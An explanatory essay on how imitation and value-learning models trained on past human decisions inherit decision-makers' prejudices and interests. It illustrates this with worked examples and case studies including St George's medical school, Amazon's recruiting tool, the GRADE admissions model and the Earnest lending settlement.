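# How models trained on consequential human decisions take on the decision-makers' biases and interests

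## What it means to learn from decisions, and to learn values from them

Banks, employers, courts and online platforms keep records of their staff's decisions, such as which applicants a recruiter shortlisted, which loans an officer refused and which posts a moderator took down. Developers use these records to train models that make or recommend similar decisions. These records are useful because an experienced loan officer, for example, knows things that nobody has managed to write down as rules, and ten years of that officer's files contain some of this knowledge in a usable form. The files also reflect whatever else influenced the officer, such as a dislike of certain applicants or a bonus for every loan approved.

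Researchers in AI safety have a related and much larger proposal, called value learning, in which a machine infers what people value, usually from how they behave, and then acts on it. The proposal responds to the difficulty of writing objectives by hand. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly, and that a machine should therefore start out uncertain about human preferences, with human behaviour as its "ultimate source of information". That behaviour includes the decisions of recruiters and loan officers, so the problem in the bank's files also arises in value learning, on a larger scale. In both cases, it is unclear whether the choices of people who are prejudiced or have a stake in the outcome can be separated into values worth serving and motives that a machine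 should leave out.

### Decision labels and outcome labels

Most models that learn from past decisions use supervised learning. A developer gathers old cases and records each one's features (the facts on file) and its label (the answer the model should learn to give). Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates this with a spam filter. People mark e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which characteristics are common in those marked as spam, such as the phrase "magic weight loss pill" or certain sending addresses. It does this in the same way whether or not the labels are correct. The resulting set of correlations is the model, which predicts the most likely label for each new e-mail.

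The choice of label hardly matters for spam, because people roughly agree on what spam is, but they agree much less on what a good employee is. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that uses "rarely late" as its label for a good employee. If staff with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

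A woman asks a bank for a $10,000 loan to buy a van for her business. An officer reviews her income, debts and credit history and approves the loan, and three years later she has repaid it. The bank can use files like hers to train two kinds of model. An imitation model is trained on decision labels, which record what the officer decided (here, "approved"), and it estimates what the bank's officers would do with an application. The other kind is trained on outcome labels, which record what happened afterwards (here, "repaid in full"), and it estimates whether the applicant would repay. If the officer had refused her because he dislikes dealing with women, the decision label would be "refused", and the imitation model would treat that as the correct answer. The file would have no outcome label, because she would have had no loan to repay.

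The two estimates can differ widely. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and debt, officers approved 70 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, and that nine in ten borrowers of either sex repaid. An imitation model that has sex among its features will return 0.7 for the men and 0.4 for the women, which correctly predicts the officers' decisions. An outcome model fitted to the loans they made would return 0.9 for everyone. A developer who reports that the imitation model is highly accurate has measured only its agreement with the officers. Measuring accuracy this way is how St George's Hospital Medical School in London and, later, Amazon could build screening tools that marked women down.

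Developers often use decision labels because they have nothing better. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that software for reading x-rays almost always learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's actual condition is rarely recorded. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. Developers want the software to learn radiologists' expertise, but the diagnoses also include their errors, which some studies suggest may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no such software that took the length of the shift into account.

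Their other example is hypothetical but easier to see. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but human umpires call strikes in an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rule allows. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. That error can be found by comparing the oval with the rulebook, whereas hiring and lending mostly have no such standard to compare a model with.

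### Bias, interest and legitimate value

A decision label can carry several things besides good judgement, and they differ in what a machine ought to do about them.

Economists have long distinguished two sources of unequal treatment. Taste-based bias, an idea from Gary Becker's 1957 work, means treating a group worse because one dislikes it or gives its interests less weight. Statistical discrimination usually means using group membership as a shortcut because the group really does differ on average; anti-discrimination law often forbids this too. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues for a third source, mistaken-belief bias, which means treating a group worse because one wrongly expects worse results from it. Fewer than 7% of the papers on discrimination in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018 built this possibility into their analysis.

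Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants playing employers saw profiles of 20 workers and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave country, gender, age and trivia such as favourite drinks, but not how well the worker had done at the task of answering a set of questions. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men, though Americans and Indians had performed equally well. An analyst who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that they disliked Americans. But when Bohren and colleagues asked the employers about their beliefs, they found that the employers expected Americans to do much worse. This mistaken belief explained most of the apparent dislike, and when employers learned the true averages, they changed their offers to a further ten workers accordingly.

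The same recorded loan refusal can come from a mistaken belief or a bad goal, and the difference matters greatly to anyone hoping to extract values from decisions. A loan officer who wrongly thinks that women default more may want exactly what the bank should want, which is loans that people repay. That goal can stay the same once the belief is corrected. An officer who refuses women out of dislike has a goal that no machine should adopt.

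In the value-learning literature, "bias" can also mean something else. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Rohin Shah uses it for cognitive biases, which are errors people make in pursuing their own ends, such as discounting the future more steeply than could plausibly be rational. Taste-based bias need not be an error in that sense, because the officer who turns away people he dislikes may be getting what he wants. A method that removed every cognitive error from his record could therefore leave his prejudice in place.

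A decision-maker's interest is what they personally gain or avoid by deciding one way, such as a bonus, re-election or less paperwork. Having such an interest requires no ill will towards anybody. Russell compares a machine and its user to an employee and an employer, and notes that the robot, unlike the employee, has no interests of its own. Even if that is true of its design, a robot trained on the employee's decisions can reproduce the pattern that the employee's interests left in them.

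The remainder is ideally legitimate value, meaning considerations that the decision-maker's role permits or requires, such as merit, mercy or public safety. A judge may show mercy in sentencing, for example, but an examiner marking anonymous scripts may not. Zuiderveen Borgesius reserves the word "discrimination" for objectionable cases and calls the neutral activity "differentiation". The distinction is useful because the purpose of a lending model is to differentiate between applicants. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and whether a ground for refusal was proper is a moral or legal judgement that the dataset does not contain.

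One could add such a column by consulting the law, but the law changes. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contained an "effects test" from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Under this test, a lender could be liable without intending to discriminate if a practice had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted the test with effect from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau maintains that the Act never covered unintended effects. On 29 October, two organisations represented by NCLC sued over this and other changes to the regulation, according to NCLC's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair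 Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A loan file from June 2026 and one from August have the same columns, so an imitation model would treat them alike, even though by August the regulation no longer required a lender to justify a criterion that disadvantaged one group more than others.

### Looking for the goal behind the action

An imitation model copies a person's actions, while value learning tries to infer the goal behind them. A machine that has inferred the goal may then act differently from the person it watched. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, describes value learning as seeing what humans do and then "trying to do what they're trying to do".

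The best-known technical method for learning values from decisions is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out as a computational problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and the machine searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is given the behaviour, which the basic version treats as the best available, and searches for a reward function that would make it so.

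The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates this with driving. To write the reward by hand, a developer would have to list everything a good driver attends to and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The inverse method starts instead from recordings of human drivers. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a measurable aspect of the situation. It then solves for the weights α that best account for how the people drove. Ng and Russell thought the reward function was worth recovering because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

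Inferred values are transferable, meaning they can still guide a system when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter always drives down the High Street, and one morning it is closed. A system that had only copied her turns would have no route to follow, but one that had inferred that she wants to reach work quickly could choose another road. In lending, a system that had inferred that an officer wants repaid loans, and had data showing that women repay as often as men, would approve applications that the officer refused in the mistaken belief that women repay less often. Shah writes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a machine with a good account of what humans care about could serve them better than they serve themselves. Getting a good account is hard because, as Ng and Russell noted, a large set of reward functions will fit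 the same behaviour.

### The argument from small cases

Hiring and lending decisions are a small, well-measured case of learning from behaviour. A bank, for example, has thousands of similar decisions on file, each with two or three possible answers. The law bars loan officers from using certain grounds, and the bank later learns whether approved loans were repaid. If methods that learn from these records cannot separate sound judgement from prejudice, that is evidence that they would also struggle to do so in value learning more generally, where the behaviour is messier and there is much less to check the result against.

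Kleinberg and colleagues come close to making this argument. They call a task an inversion problem when its goal is to infer a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure, and they put résumé screening and judges' rulings in the same class as social media feeds. They argue that more data improves predictions of behaviour but does not by itself improve inferences about the mental state behind it. They cite an audit of Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. The difference is both encouraging and worrying, because it means that some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of what people want than others.

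One doubt about generalizing from small cases to large ones is that most of the small systems only imitate. A résumé screener has no representation of what recruiters are trying to achieve, so when it copies their prejudice, it shows the effects of copying, and value learning is supposed to work differently. This is a fair objection to any quick inference from a failed hiring tool.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from decisions, starts from the same record of decisions as imitation does, so it can also pick up the decision-makers' prejudices. If the features include the applicant's sex and the officers consistently refused women, the weights that best explain their choices will include a negative weight on being a woman. That prejudice would then appear in the results as one of the officers' goals.

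Imitation and value learning are also less distinct than the objection requires. In *What is narrow value learning?* Shah counts imitation as the simplest form of value learning within a limited domain, and observes that most work on inverse reinforcement learning has also been aimed at such domains. The training of large language models combines the two. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) class the first stages, in which a model learns to predict human text, as imitation, and the later stage that uses human preferences as inverse reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a person picks the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The wider the gap in scores, the higher the probability the model assigns to that choice. Each pick is a decision label, so it can carry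 the biases and interests of the person who made it.

The other doubt is that the domains are narrow. A loan officer answers one kind of question, at work, about strangers, under a bank's rules. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so a machine must predict the rest from a limited sample. It proposes that this is possible because human values have a rational structure that lets a machine infer one value from others. If that is right, a lending record may be an unfairly hard test of whether a machine can learn values from decisions. The record contains one fragment of the officer's values and none of the others that might correct it, such as a sincere belief in equal treatment that the officer expresses everywhere except in lending decisions.

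The narrowness of lending decisions makes other things easier, though, because the options are few and many of the forbidden grounds are already written down. A method that separates prejudice from judgement in lending might depend on those aids, so its success would transfer to broader decisions less readily than it seems. If a method failed in lending despite those aids, the failure would be harder to dismiss, unless the wider record of a person's life supplies what the loan files lack.

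## How a model fitted to past decisions takes over their prejudice

The calculation that lets an imitation model pick up a recruiter's skill also lets it pick up the recruiter's prejudice, as a small invented example shows. A recruiter shortlists people for a job partly on a recorded score, m, such as a test mark out of ten. The rest of the decision depends on an impression, u, which she forms while reading the file and never writes down, and which is equally likely to fall anywhere from −2 to 2. She also demands more of women than of men. She shortlists an applicant when

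m + u ≥ 5 + p·g

Here g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and p is the size of the prejudice, 1 point in this example.

A man who scores exactly 5 needs an impression of 0 or better to be shortlisted, and half of these men make one. A woman with the same score needs 1 or better, which is the top quarter of the range, so the recruiter shortlists 50% of these men and 25% of these women. The gap is 25 percentage points at every score from 4 to 7, and a woman with a 6 has the same chance as a man with a 5.

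A developer now trains an imitation model on thousands of the recruiter's decisions, with the score and the applicant's sex as features. Because the recruiter's impression is not on file, the model cannot distinguish between women who scored 5 and must give them all the same probability. Training selects the probability that fits the old decisions with the least error. Suppose that 100 women scored 5 and the recruiter shortlisted 25 of them. If the model returns q for each woman, and the developer measures error as the squared difference between q and the label (1 for shortlisted, 0 for rejected), the total error is 25(1 − q)² + 75q². This is smallest when q is 0.25. The same calculation for the men gives 0.5, so an accurate model reproduces the recruiter's rates exactly. If the developer raised the women's figure to 0.5 to make the model fairer, the model would look worse because the measured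 error on those 100 files would rise from 18.75 to 25.

The model would learn the same rates whether the recruiter disliked women or wrongly believed that the test overstated their ability by a point. The number of women also makes no difference, as long as there are enough files to estimate their rate. If p were 0, the model would return 0.5 for both sexes even if only one applicant in twenty was a woman. The model's probabilities are the recruiter's past rates, but an employer who applies a cut-off to them can change the gap a great deal, as a later section explains.

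### Deleting sex from the data

Deleting the column that records sex may not remove the prejudice, because other details on a résumé can indicate an applicant's sex. Suppose that half the applicants are women, and that 40% of the women and none of the men list a women's club on their résumés. The club has no bearing on the job, and the recruiter may never have noticed it. The table shows what happens to applicants with a score of 5.

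| Applicants with a score of 5 | Number in every 100 | Share the recruiter shortlisted | Model's prediction without sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who list the club | 20 | 25% | 25% |
| Women who do not | 30 | 25% | 40.6% |
| Men | 50 | 50% | 40.6% |

Everyone who lists the club is a woman, so the model still predicts 25% for that group. It cannot distinguish the other women from the men, so it predicts their combined average, 40.6%, for all 80 of them. The average prediction is now 34.4% for women and 40.6% for men.

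Deleting the column has cut the gap from 25 points to about 6. Women who do not list the club gain more than 15 points, but women who list it gain nothing. Two women with the same score now get different predictions if only one lists the club, a distinction the recruiter never made.

Adding more proxies widens the gap again. Suppose the data also show that half of the women who do not list the club went to a women's college. Only 15 women in every 100 applicants are now indistinguishable from the 50 men, and the model predicts 44.2% for that group. The women's average falls to 30.8%, and the gap widens to 13.5 points. In general, the gap is the original 25 points multiplied by how well the remaining features separate the sexes. This separation is the women's average probability of being a woman, as estimated from those features, minus the men's average. It is 0.25 with the club alone and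 0.54 with the club and the college. As it approaches 1, the gap approaches the full 25 points, even though the data still have no column for sex.

Real résumés contain thousands of weak proxies for the applicant's sex. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, looked for them in 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men's and women's résumés that showed similar experience, education and skills, so that occupation would not reveal the applicant's sex. They then trained classifiers to tell the men's résumés from the women's. After they deleted names, e-mail addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress", a simple classifier based on word frequencies still scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BigBird, a language model that can also use style and context, scored 0.82. The verbs that pointed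 to a woman included "brainstormed" and "volunteered", and those that pointed to a man included "overhauled" and "surpassed".

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained BigBird on the firms' actual decisions, with a callback as the label, which made it an imitation model. They then deleted the words most predictive of sex in larger and larger batches, up to 40,000 words. The sex classifier's score fell to 0.54, although they did not retrain it after each deletion, and a retrained classifier might have found substitutes. The callback model did not become less accurate until the sex classifier's score had fallen to about 0.7. In the running example, ignoring the club makes the model less accurate, because the club helps to predict a prejudiced recruiter's decisions. Since the early deletions did not reduce accuracy, the result suggests that callbacks at these firms did not depend much on the deleted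 words, unless other words made up for them. The experiment measured the trade-off between hiding sex and predicting callbacks, so it does not show how much the callback model lowered women's scores.

Synthetic data can show the effect on women's scores directly, because researchers know what the fair answer would have been. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 invented CVs, each with a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained models only on the biased scores, since a real employer would rarely have anything else, and kept the fair scores for checking. They repeated the experiment with nine ways of turning text into numbers. The models' top 100 included 90–98% of the men who belonged there on the fair scores, but only 35–47% of the women who did.

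Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The women's figure rose to 61–71% and the men's fell to 78–86%, which closed most of the gap. Classifiers could still identify the sex of 75–80% of the candidates. Training the model to discard information that reveals gender also reduced the gap when the explicit words were still present, but by less than removing them did.

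### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented real case is more than forty years old and involved no machine learning. Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to decide which applicants the school should interview. He wanted to save work, and the school hoped the program would also remove inconsistencies in how staff handled applications. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes the case.

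Franglen built the program by hand, studying how the staff made their choices, writing rules to match, and adjusting them until, by 1979, the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. A modern developer of an imitation model would leave the adjusting to an algorithm, but the goal would still be to match past decisions. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record.

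Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode* that he walked past an open office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the applicant would get an interview with the first score but not with the second. The penalty for being non-Caucasian was much larger than that for being a woman.

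Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that up to 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but the school interviewed only about a quarter of them, so the refusals could equal roughly one interview in eight. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

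Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only passed on bias the school already had. If so, the 90–95% correlation partly measured how well Franglen had reproduced the panel's prejudice. The school had little reason to see it that way. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong. But he also cites an internal memo showing that Evans raised concerns in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep them confidential. Lowry and Macpherson, by contrast, reported that many staff did not know what the program contained and that those who did had failed to report the bias.

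St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so a program fitted to another school's decisions might have been more prejudiced. But the other schools had no program to inspect. At St George's, Collier could measure the prejudice by changing two entries on a screen. The same test would have been less clean on the panel itself, because its members might have remembered the file.

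### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a more familiar example, but the evidence that it copied anyone's decisions is weaker. The usual source is Dastin's Reuters article of October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which was based on interviews with five people who knew the project. Dastin reported that Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, and that the tool rated candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

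By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources acknowledged that this was no guarantee against other forms of discrimination. Removing the penalty on "women's" would still leave other proxies for gender in place, such as the preference for "captured".

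The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations.

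Dastin describes models that learned from patterns in ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but never says what label the models were trained to predict. Later accounts tend to supply one. Parasurama and Sedoc, for example, write that the model had learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. That may be correct, but a shortage of women among the applicants would not be enough to teach a model this. In the running example, the model's prediction for women depends on what fraction of them the recruiter shortlists, however few apply. If Amazon trained its models on who was hired, a penalty on the word "women's" would suggest that women had been hired less often than men with similar résumés.

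Amazon may instead have trained the models to find people whose résumés resembled those of past applicants. A word that was rare in those résumés could then count against anyone who used it, even if recruiters had treated every woman fairly. This design is plausible because one of the team's goals was to search the web for people worth recruiting. The models' results were also nearly random. A tool that recommends unqualified people has not learned much about recruiters' decisions, so its treatment of women may have had some other source. Amazon's models disadvantaged women, but the article does not establish that they did so by copying prejudiced choices.

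At least one commercial vendor, pymetrics, has screened applicants by their resemblance to existing staff. It built screening models for 156 employers. For each job, it used the profiles of at least 50 current employees as examples of what the employer wanted, and random profiles from its own database as examples of what the employer did not want. Past hiring shapes such a model because the employer chose those employees, but the random profiles are not people the employer rejected. The model's only information about applicants was how they played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability, so it could not learn from names or clubs.

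*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between 2018 and 2022. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. By this standard, the models disadvantaged Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, although pymetrics had tried to remove such effects from every model. The overall figures did not show these disparities. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within the four-fifths limit. The paper does not trace the disparities to their source. The employees chosen as examples for the models may have been unrepresentative, or the games used to assess applicants may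 have favoured some groups.

### The GRADE admissions model

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE between 2013 and 2019 because it was receiving more PhD applications than its staff could read properly. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013, *GRADE*) trained the model on 1,467 applications from the previous four years, with the committee's decision to admit or reject as the label. Although this label is clear, the bias is uncertain. GRADE multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results, and converted the total, t, into a probability of admission, 1/(1 + e^−t).

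GRADE's features included grades, test scores, research area, preferred supervisor and the wording of recommendation letters. Letters with words such as "best" and "research" made admission more likely, and letters with "good" and "programming" made it less likely. GRADE also used the applicant's previous universities, which staff had sorted into "elite", "good" and "other", and a separate feature reflected how often the committee had admitted past applicants from the same institution. Waters and Miikkulainen had no reliable way to extract publications or awards, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

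In 2013 the committee admitted 92 of 588 applicants, and GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly. As Waters and Miikkulainen point out, this was only slightly better than the 84.4% that a program rejecting everyone would have achieved. GRADE was much better at finding weak applications, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. Reviewers therefore fully read mainly the applications in the middle of the ranking and briefly checked the rest, which cut the estimated reviewing time from 549 hours to 145. However, the reviewers could see GRADE's scores, which may have influenced some of the decisions it predicted correctly.

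The main evidence that GRADE was fair comes from an experiment in which its developers gave it the applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin. All three received a weight of zero, and Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the committee had decided on academic merit. The result makes a large, direct penalty on women or minorities less likely. But to keep the model simple, the training method penalised every nonzero weight, and only 58 of the 427 features received one. Gender would receive a weight only if adding it to the other features improved the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty. If those features already contained most of the same information, gender's weight could be zero while the prejudice operated through them.

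Critics made a similar point when GRADE came to wider attention in late 2020. According to Inside Higher Ed, they argued that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommendation letters are known to describe women differently from men. Because one of the model's features was based on past admissions from each university, any unfair rejections of applicants from a women's college would have lowered the scores of later applicants from that college. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody appeared to have checked how scores differed between groups.

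Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, objected that GRADE had preserved whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted that human review was much of a safeguard, since a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently. Waters and Miikkulainen had expected the training data to grow each year as the committee made new decisions. If the department retrained GRADE this way, it was using decisions that GRADE had already influenced. The university declined to say whether it had told applicants about the screening or about storing their data for retraining, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020).

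The university gave two reasons for abandoning GRADE. On 1 December 2020 the department wrote on Twitter that it had phased GRADE out because it was aware that such systems could encode bias. A spokesperson later told The Register that changes in the data and software had made the system increasingly difficult to maintain. The university did not say in either statement that GRADE had been biased, and Miikkulainen maintained that, as far as the developers could measure, it had added no bias. This does not answer Rolston's objection, because a model that adds no bias of its own can still preserve the committee's.

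### Recent evidence on hiring models

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023 a model has first shown them 100 suggested candidates, which they are free to ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared women's chances of selection with men's across 58,765 vacancies, using a ratio in which 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters ignored the suggestions and 0.854 when they looked at them and also searched for themselves. It would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had contacted the model's top candidates directly.

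Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model's low figure may reflect historical bias learned from the years when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. But its developers trained it on feedback from candidates, who could respond positively or negatively to the job a recruiter had sent them, rather than on the recruiters' choices. Kaya and Bogers's earlier paper on the model, *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting* (2023), describes the data as past matches and mismatches between jobs and résumés. The recruiters' habits could still have affected the model indirectly, because only the people they contacted could give feedback.

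The ratios also have other possible explanations. Kaya and Bogers compared the selected candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so a large number of vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if no one was biased. Recruiters also chose when to use the suggestions, so the vacancies with the best ratio may have differed from the rest in other ways.

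Some employers try to correct a screening model's results by requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, found that this works less well the more closely the model agrees with the manager who makes the final choice. If fewer women than men apply, the employer has to shortlist women with lower scores to make the numbers equal. A manager whose judgement matches the model's will rank those additional women below the other candidates and hire no more women than before. If the manager's judgement were unrelated to the model's, about half of the people hired would be women. Simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms supported this prediction. This can happen even if the manager is not prejudiced. The effect is especially awkward for imitation models, because their developers aim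 for close agreement with the people who make the decisions.

Employers can also screen résumés with general-purpose language models, which need no training on the employer's own past decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test of 14 such models on pairs of applications, based on field experiments with real employers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points, in line with the racial gap in those experiments, and men by 1.9. Models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap, and the racial gap sometimes reversed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that 29 language models tended to favour women and Black candidates and to penalise disabled candidates. It links the size of these effects to alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

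The field experiments found a bias against Black candidates, so a tool that prefers them is unlikely to have learned this by copying past hiring. A disparity in a tool's results is therefore weak evidence that it learned from prejudiced decisions, unless one also knows what its developers trained it on.

Rejected applicants seldom have that information, although two American lawsuits make claims about it. Arshon Harper, representing himself, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in August 2025 after it rejected him for about 150 jobs. According to a law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, Harper alleges that the company's iCIMS screening software scored applicants on proxies for race, such as their schools, zip codes and employment histories. Another firm's newsletter, Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief*, adds his allegation that the scoring relied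 on historical hiring data and so brought past human bias into the system. These are claims in a complaint, and summaries of it differ on whether Sirius XM rejected Harper for every job, as Metz Lewis reports, or for all but one, as National Law Review does.

In the other case, Mobley v. Workday, a court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim that Workday's screening tools disproportionately rejected applicants on grounds such as race, age or disability. According to Clark Hill's *Artificial Discrimination*, the court allowed that claim because the plaintiff had never passed Workday's initial screening and had alleged bias in the company's training data. The court was deciding only whether the claim was plausible enough to proceed, so it took his factual allegations as true, and its ruling is not evidence of what the training data contained.

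## Models trained on lending, sentencing and moderation decisions

Many decisions on loans, sentences and online comments are public, so outsiders can study them more easily than decisions on job applicants. US lenders report their mortgage decisions to the government, many courts open their records, and researchers can see which comments disappear from a website. It is harder to find out how a company or a court turned such decisions into a model. An investigation of a student lender in Massachusetts gives a partial account of one case.

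### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending. The details come from the state Attorney General's Office's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, and are allegations that Earnest denied.

According to the Attorney General, Earnest's models scored each application and recommended whether to approve it and at what interest rate. Company policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override it themselves. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers lead to high incomes. Some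 applicants with similar finances received different decisions, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

Staff discretion allegedly entered two of Earnest's models in different ways. For the refinancing model, people chose the variables and weights without firm procedures for checking that the variables predicted default, so human judgement entered through the model's design rather than its labels. In 2019 Earnest began offering new student loans, and it allegedly designed the model for these, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing applicants. If so, this second model was an imitation model, and the decisions it copied probably included the underwriters' overrides. The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), does not distinguish between the two models and says that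 Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

The Attorney General reports no racial gap for either the overrides or the model that copied them, but does allege that Earnest never tested its models for such gaps. The settlement document alleges a racial disparity from the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The refinancing model used this rate until September 2017, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of it. The rate is based on loan outcomes, so it could have lowered their scores even if every underwriter had been fair. The document also alleges that Earnest automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card until June 2023, under a rule that Earnest wrote itself rather than one a model learned from past decisions.

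According to another allegation, staff who declined an application had to choose one to three reasons from a menu that lacked some factors the models used, at various times including school rank and type of degree. When the real reason was missing, staff allegedly picked another. A model trained on those entries would have learned some reasons that nobody had acted on.

Earnest must now keep a fuller record of each application: the facts it used, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the decision and, for loans it makes, any later default. An auditor could use those records to compare the model's predictions with what staff did in response.

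### Models trained on mortgage decisions

Researchers cannot easily tell from the public record of US mortgage applications how much prejudice influenced lenders' decisions. In 2019 lenders approved 89.8% of white applicants for home-purchase loans and 76.7% of Black applicants, according to *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021). The public data omit credit scores, so some of that gap may reflect financial differences that lenders could see but researchers cannot.

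Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, avoided this problem by adding a known amount of prejudice to real decisions. Tenev, who works for a US banking regulator, had data on about two million applications from 2018, including credit scores. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic applicants and 6.2% of everyone else. Tenev picked approved Hispanic applicants at random and changed their approvals to denials until the group's denial rate roughly doubled, to 19.3%. Tenev then trained an imitation model on the altered record using XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees. The model's features included credit score, income, debt, property value and county, but not ethnicity.

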